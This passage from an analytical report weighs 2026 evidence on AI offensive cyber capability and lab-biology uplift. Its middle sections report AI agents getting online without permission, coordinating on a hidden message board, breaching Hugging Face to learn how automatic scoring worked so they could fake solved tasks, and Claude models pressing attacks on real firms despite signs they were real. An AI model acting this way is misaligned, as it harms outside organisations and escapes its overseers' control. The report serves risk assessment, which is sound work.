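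The measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. When a model passes nearly every task, AISI can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. AISI could not calculate a horizon for the latest models without the token limit, so it kept the limit even though it knew this understated their ability.

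The direction of the trend is more certain than its exact rate. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Using results from METR, the independent evaluator, AISI calculated that the horizon for general software tasks had doubled about every 4.2 months.

### Was Mythos really a leap?

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in the ability both to find vulnerabilities and to exploit them. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each ability.

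Tests provide strong evidence of a leap in AI's ability to build exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure this ability, into a single score. On that score, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

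People disagreed partly because they had tested different versions of Mythos Preview. Those who found it very close to GPT-5.5 were right about the early version they tested, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Many older tests had also become too easy to separate the best models.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities rose sharply at organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that lets selected partners use Mythos Preview to secure their software. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

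The sceptics' best evidence comes from the curl project. Its widely used code for transferring data is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before trying Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This result counts against the idea that Mythos Preview can find a whole class of flaws that other models miss. It is weaker evidence about ordinary software, because curl may have had very few flaws left to find.

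On balance, the sceptics argued well about discovery but poorly about exploitation. An attacker needs both, so a large improvement in exploitation matters even if models could already find plenty of flaws. Better models also help defenders. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery came largely from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves people a lot of checking. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence either way, because GPT-5.5 had only recently been released and Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public.

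Any lead Mythos had did not last. In June, ExploitBench was one of the newer tests on which the best models still had room to improve. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs websites' code, and scores how far the model gets in exploiting each one. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score.

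### Senator Warner's account

In June, US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, made a much stronger claim about Mythos. He told a Senate hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that this took hours, not weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

Warner spoke on 11 June at a Senate Banking Committee hearing titled "AI and the American Dream" (Huamani, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*). He mentioned the test only briefly. The committee's page on the hearing, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security* (2026), links to the video but leads with another senator's concerns about advanced chips reaching China.

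Shashank Joshi, defence editor at *The Economist*, had quoted Warner accurately, but later said that people were sharing the quote without a crucial fact. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that the episode was an authorised exercise on government networks, and that nobody had used Mythos to attack the United States.

An unnamed US official then gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive systems and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

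"Broke into" and "identified vulnerabilities" describe very different results. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him in private, and the official was anonymous, so neither account is easy to check. It is also unclear how many systems the exercise covered, what access the model had at the start and how much help people gave it. In both accounts, Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in systems that the government had strong reasons to protect. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model could have taken over those systems.

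That month, more than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", in a letter quoted by SecurityWeek. They were asking the Trump administration to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger, but Epoch AI's finding on the discovery of flaws partly supports them.

### GPT-6 Astra on real software

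Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra are more informative than Warner's remark because the company published its scores. It worked with OpenAI and compared the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main test, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set route to success. Another, CyScenarioBench, consists of long attacks with many stages. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

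| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but this was a poor guide to the results, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, though neither solved any Elite challenges.

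During testing, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-day vulnerabilities. One was in a widely used database program and could have let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common web browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections for the test, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to attack an ordinary user in the same way. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected companies and projects.

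Irregular concluded that attackers could use GPT-6 Astra to put real systems at meaningful risk, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", meaning systems set up to resist attack. The second finding is limited to these tests, and most organisations don't run fully hardened systems.

The scores also allow a rough comparison between companies. In June, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that different companies' results were comparable. If the scenarios have not changed since, GPT-6 Astra's 59% is a large advance on both.

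### A network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no planted route for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

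GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the company's research systems in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought more time or different instructions might have helped it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

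These results are much more decisive than April's 3 out of 10. A model with a true success rate below 78% would get 12 out of 12 less than one time in twenty. AISI gave the models a goal but no hints about how to reach it. It reported that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Most headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compared that time with the five months it took to create the test range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build it, and nobody has reported how long human attackers would need.

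AISI listed several ways in which Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Most importantly, a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though the models still had no login details. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from a foothold inside it, but weak evidence that they can break in from outside. It is still concerning, because criminals often get that first foothold in other ways, such as with a stolen password. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

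AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate.

The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure what they can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model. OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards for the launch, but public access to these capabilities still depends on how well the safeguards hold. When AISI examined GPT-5.5's safeguards, its researchers needed six hours to develop a method that defeated them on every malicious cyber request they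 tried, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its protections, but AISI could not confirm whether the final version worked.

Other features of the test probably made the danger look smaller than it is. The models worked without human help, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a skilled attacker. Thesis9 quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, models with this ability could be available to download in the first half of 2027.

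GPT-6 Astra beat a hardened network in AISI's tests but failed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's. The targets were different, which could explain the gap. AISI's network, Zero Energy, has many connected machines, and an attacker can get a long way by combining small weaknesses between them. Many of Irregular's challenges require a model to defeat a particular product. "Hardened" also has no fixed standard, and Irregular's Elite challenges may be harder.

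The difference matters because a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold either by building zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems or by carrying out a new kind of attack from a broad goal. Irregular's results give little reason to think that GPT-6 Astra can do the first. AISI said that the Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached the Critical level, but it does so only by showing that they can do the second.

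AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy and expects to add other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 have no comparable results yet, so OpenAI's lead on this range may only reflect that its models were tested first.

The biggest gap in the evidence is still that the tests included no human defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. A security team would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run. Irregular also found almost no progress in evading detection, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and its predecessor 51%. A well-staffed bank might therefore catch an attack that would have succeeded on the range. A small firm with nobody watching its network at night is in much the same position as Zero Energy, probably with weaker protections. The NCSC's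 response to the results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warned that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

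## Real intrusions carried out with or by AI

Real intrusions can show how AI-assisted attacks fare against organisations that are trying to stop them, which AISI's ranges could not. But the public record is patchy, and much of it comes from AI companies' reports about their own models.

### Attacks directed by people

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using its programming assistant, Claude Code, to try to break into targets around the world. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2026 Anthropic more cautiously called it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". Smith (2025) reported that the company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI.

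In this campaign the model ran commands, exploited flaws, stole login details and made tactical decisions, and people stepped in only at a few key moments. Anthropic later compared the campaign with other attacks using a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and found that it used about as many techniques as many medium-risk users did. Anthropic still gave it 100, the highest possible score, on its own risk scale. The company argued that the danger came mainly from how much of the attack the model could run by itself.

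Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for the more complex job of moving through a network they had already entered. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

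Anthropic considers this rise consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but it is also consistent with Anthropic getting better at catching the dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose 900 attackers use Claude in each half-year, and 300 of them are medium risk or higher. If Anthropic catches a fifth of all attackers in the first half-year, it bans 60 of the riskier ones and 120 of the others, so the riskier ones make up 33% of the bans. If it then catches half of the riskier attackers and a fifth of the others, it bans 150 and 120, and the share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed. The published percentages can't rule out this kind of explanation.

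The banned accounts also exclude people who used another company's model, an open-weight model or no AI, and those who misused Claude without getting caught. Anthropic studied only the banned accounts it had enough detail on, so the sample probably over-represents people who did a lot. The 67.3% therefore applies only to this selected group of Claude users, and doesn't mean that attackers prepare two-thirds of all cyberattacks with AI. The study is better evidence of what attackers do with a model than of how many attackers use one.

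### Spies and extortionists in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies. It copied email from at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

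AI allowed this group to recover more quickly after defenders noticed it. Spies normally use a set of malicious programs until security companies learn to recognise them, and then have to spend time and money building new ones. This group's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its programs and, if so, reworked them automatically. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden onto defenders, though it said only that attackers could now outpace detection "at least in theory". People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen material and refined the automated work when necessary.

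The extortion cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could control the current in an energy company's electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but extortionists have reason to exaggerate.

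Much of the attacks' scale came from targeting software suppliers, because one break-in could expose many customers. One breach gave the criminals data belonging to about 200 organisations, and another reached thousands. The attacks were also fast. In one case, an intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The criminals decided whom to attack and whom to extort, but they typically gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and often didn't understand the networks it was exploring.

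Both groups were formidable without AI, so their cases mainly suggest that it makes strong attackers faster. A proper measure of uplift would require knowing how long the same people would have taken without AI, which nobody knows. Anthropic also claims that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its best example is a single French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic believes that a campaign against so many victims would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement.

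Another of its cases less clearly involves amateurs. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

None of the attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable classes, so their results came from models weaker than Mythos Preview. A Russian-speaking extortionist tried to get something better, attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with the stated aim of getting into an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

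Evidence from outside Anthropic is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In May, O'Brien (2026) reported in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* that Google had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw at another company. Google shared little about the attackers or their target.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), in a September case a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the campaign, so this evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's view of its own customers. Google sells both AI and security services, so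 it has its own interest in the subject, but the speed is similar to what Anthropic saw in the ShinyHunters cases.

Microsoft also reported in July on part of the Russian operation, in which the group used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. According to Anthropic, Microsoft's report covered how the group stole data and delivered malware. The report therefore gives more support to Anthropic's claim that the attacks took place than to Anthropic's account of what AI contributed.

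### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without any person choosing the target. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hard hacking tasks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to have no internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

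OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face about a week after the breach, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The dates below come from that article, from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

- 12 May: During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal system for storing software. The system becomes a makeshift message board.
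- 26 May: An agent gets onto the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this activity in late May.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call decide that they don't need to stop the test.
- 4–8 July: The agents' heavy use crashes the storage system. Security staff rebuild it, which happens to wipe the message board, and testing resumes. By 8 July the agents have a new board and are back online.
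- 10–13 July: An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Agents use them to break into the company's servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected.
- 19–21 July: An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, which have also gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The next day the staff link them to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI admits responsibility.

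Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, partly because it used AI to sort its security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI had tested, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

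The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, studied the week from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Forlini reported that they counted about 1,200 agents exchanging some 70,000 messages on the message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites a Bloomberg report that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. That compares one person with hundreds of agents working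 at once, but an attacker who can pay for hundreds of agents doesn't have to recruit hundreds of hackers.

### Why the agents did it

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to cheat by stealing the test's answers. But METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make it look as if they had solved the tasks properly. OpenAI later explained that its version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to fool, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

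In written reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." That makes it hard to accept Fortune's (2026) statement in July that the models "were not explicitly hacking into Hugging Face". Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may still have been right that the agents didn't set out to cause damage.

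OpenAI traced the behaviour to several causes. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for solving tasks by forbidden methods, which may have taught them to look for such methods. The agents also rarely gave up. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents picked up goals from one another, so an agent that began with one narrow task could end up working for what some of them called the "swarm".

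These causes of the agents' misbehaviour do not explain why OpenAI took so long to stop the agents. Its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, said that she was "taken aback" by how long AI companies had taken to detect such behaviour, and that they had not monitored their models in real time. OpenAI has since conceded that it could have responded earlier.

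### Testing errors at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while collecting records for METR, the company found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its search had missed. It disclosed that case in September, after widening the search to about 481 million records and finding nothing else as serious.

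In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left the connection open.

| Model | Effect on real organisations | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Attacked after it was unable to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded one company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
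| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems ran, then got into a security company's database | Concluded that it was in a simulation and carried on |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's online application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Two of the first three victims had not noticed anything before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

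In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models had wrongly but perhaps reasonably believed that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had withdrawn that account, at least as a full explanation. It found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

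The strongest support for this came from an experiment with Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from points partway through. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. They also restarted the internal research model that had stopped by itself. It continued its attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop in July's account may have been luck.

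In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a setup error like Anthropic's, whereas OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet on their own. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reported that Irregular, which ran the test, had told Reuters that it was the "exact same" problem and had involved no sophisticated hacking.

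Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, but Google kept quiet about it for months, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). By the time Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, it was one of the only large AI developers that had not disclosed such a lapse, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that, according to Google, Gemini had mistaken the companies for authorised targets and stopped once it determined that they were real. Google said that the intrusions had caused no damage and that it didn't regard them as misalignment.

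Google may be right, but Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution. Anthropic also blamed the test setup at first, and changed its mind only after studying its models' reasoning in detail.

Irregular ran the tests in Meta's case, Google's three and at least three of Anthropic's four. Anthropic says that one partner built all four of its tests. Most or all of these incidents trace back to one company's mistakes, so they are not independent evidence that models often escape. They are better evidence of what models do when someone else's mistake gives them a way out.

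On 4 August, the UK's AISI reported a separate case in which its testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the access was deliberate, a setup error can't explain the case.

### The damage so far, and Altman's forecast

None of these events comes close to California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses. The victims lost data, credentials and control of some of their systems. The published accounts describe no deaths or injuries, no disabled hospitals or power grids, and no malware that spread worldwide as NotPetya did.

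The ShinyHunters breach, which reached thousands of organisations, is the most likely to have been very expensive, but Anthropic did not estimate its cost. If it affected 2,000 organisations, they would have to lose an average of $500,000 each for the total to reach $1 billion. Anthropic reported the sum demanded in only one extortion attempt, in which the Russian-speaking criminal who later attacked AI companies sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. It would take 400 payments of $2.5 million to reach $1 billion.

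The Hugging Face breach seems to fit the other half of the legal definition, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Only the small amount of harm keeps it outside the definition. The harm could have been greater, because many developers download models and data from Hugging Face, and an intruder who altered those files could have reached many of them, but the agents had a different goal. Mythos 5's malicious software spread in a similar way on a small scale. It was publicly available for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it.

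The modest part of Altman's April forecast, that significant cyber threats would arrive within a year, has already come true. About three months later, his own company's models hacked a startup, which he called "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

The "world-shaking" attack that he agreed was possible in 2026 had not happened by 5 December. This doesn't prove him wrong, but it is evidence against the view that such an attack was likely. Some harm from 2026 may still be hidden, though an attack on that scale would be hard to miss. Spies try not to be noticed, and at least two of the companies that Claude broke into did not know until Anthropic told them.

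People disagree about how much the intrusions that nobody ordered reveal about future attacks. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI* argues that AI developers and their testing partners could have contained all of them with better safeguards and monitoring. After the incidents, OpenAI and other companies signed an open letter on cyber defence. Responding to the letter, Jake Williams of the security research firm IANS told the magazine that he suspected the companies of trying to change the story from "we screwed up" to one in which AI-powered break-ins are inevitable.

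He has a point about the cause, since no outsider would have suffered if the tests had been properly sealed. But better-sealed tests would not stop a criminal from deliberately using similar agents to attack a company. Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future told Axios in July that anyone waiting for the first criminal copycat was wasting time. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, models that match GPT-5.6 Sol would be available to download between November 2026 and February 2027. The research model that led the attack was more capable, so an open-weight equivalent may take longer.

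## What experiments show about AI help with laboratory biology

Because a model can't do laboratory work by itself, researchers who study biological uplift have to compare what people achieve with and without AI help. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence still comes from written tests.

Models have outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, outperformed 94% of the virologists (METR, 2026).

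### Why a high score is not enough

An expert who writes a test question describes the problem in the right technical terms and includes the relevant facts. A beginner whose experiment has failed has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details are relevant and describe them to the model. Then they have to judge whether the answer is good and carry it out by hand. A model can score highly on the test without helping the beginner with any of these steps.

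Some of what the beginner lacks is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly, such as telling at a glance whether cells in a dish look healthy. This has reassured many people, who reason that a terrorist with a chatbot would still lack the skills of a trained biologist.

Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, suggest in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that that comfort may be misplaced. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They also note that thousands of students, some still at school, enter a genetic engineering competition every year.

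The dispute is partly about which skills a dangerous project would need and partly about whether AI can supply them. An experiment can help answer the second question by putting beginners in a laboratory and giving only some of them access to AI.

### Active Site's trial

The largest public experiment of this kind is a *randomised controlled trial*, in which researchers assign people to groups at random and treat the groups differently in one respect. If participants chose whether to use AI, the most motivated might all choose it, and researchers couldn't tell whether the AI or the motivation had helped. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is probably the cause.

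Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological science.

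The researchers assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of genetic material. Together, these tasks represented the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could not ask a person for technical help.

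The AI group used mid-2025 frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. The models ran without their safety filters, so filter refusals can't explain a poor result.

Active Site registered its main question publicly before the trial started, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. These safeguards matter because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, which might welcome a finding that AI gives little help. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

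The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

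AI made no detectable difference to completing the core tasks. The AI group's best result was in growing cells, where it succeeded more often and about six days sooner. If AI had no effect, a gap in success rates at least that large in its favour would occur 5.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figure was 2.5%.

Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI did improve performance at growing cells. It probably did, but their claim is a little strong because the evidence is moderate. They tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, and with four independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value falling below 5% by luck is nearly one in five. Leaving out people who attended irregularly also weakens the protection of random assignment, because people may have dropped out for reasons connected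 with their group.

### What nine completions can and can't show

The main comparison depends on just nine people, so a couple of lucky or unlucky participants could change the result, and the statistics reflect this uncertainty.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly, the interval contains the true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from 1.6% to 17% under this interval. Values near the middle fit better than those at the ends, but the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubled the chance of success.

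With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for the trial's statistical test to detect a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a benefit if AI had doubled the odds of finishing (raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%), and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

The trial was this weak because the tasks were much harder than expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to guess the rates for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median guesses were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

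The trial refutes the guess that about a quarter of novices with AI would finish, but not the guess that AI roughly doubles success. Four of the 77 novices with AI finished, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%, well below the guessed 27%. The guessed ratio, 27% to 12%, is about 2.3, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. A fivefold benefit is outside that interval.

Virologists guessed worst, with medians of 30% and 40%. People with a record of accurate forecasting guessed 8% and 16%. Only 17 virologists took part, so this could be chance, but it fits the idea that experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. It is also weak evidence against Jia and colleagues' view that basic laboratory work comes quickly. The cell-growing result supports their view, because more than half of the group without AI succeeded with no teacher.

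Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results from easier tasks help to estimate the effect on harder ones. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and the data, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

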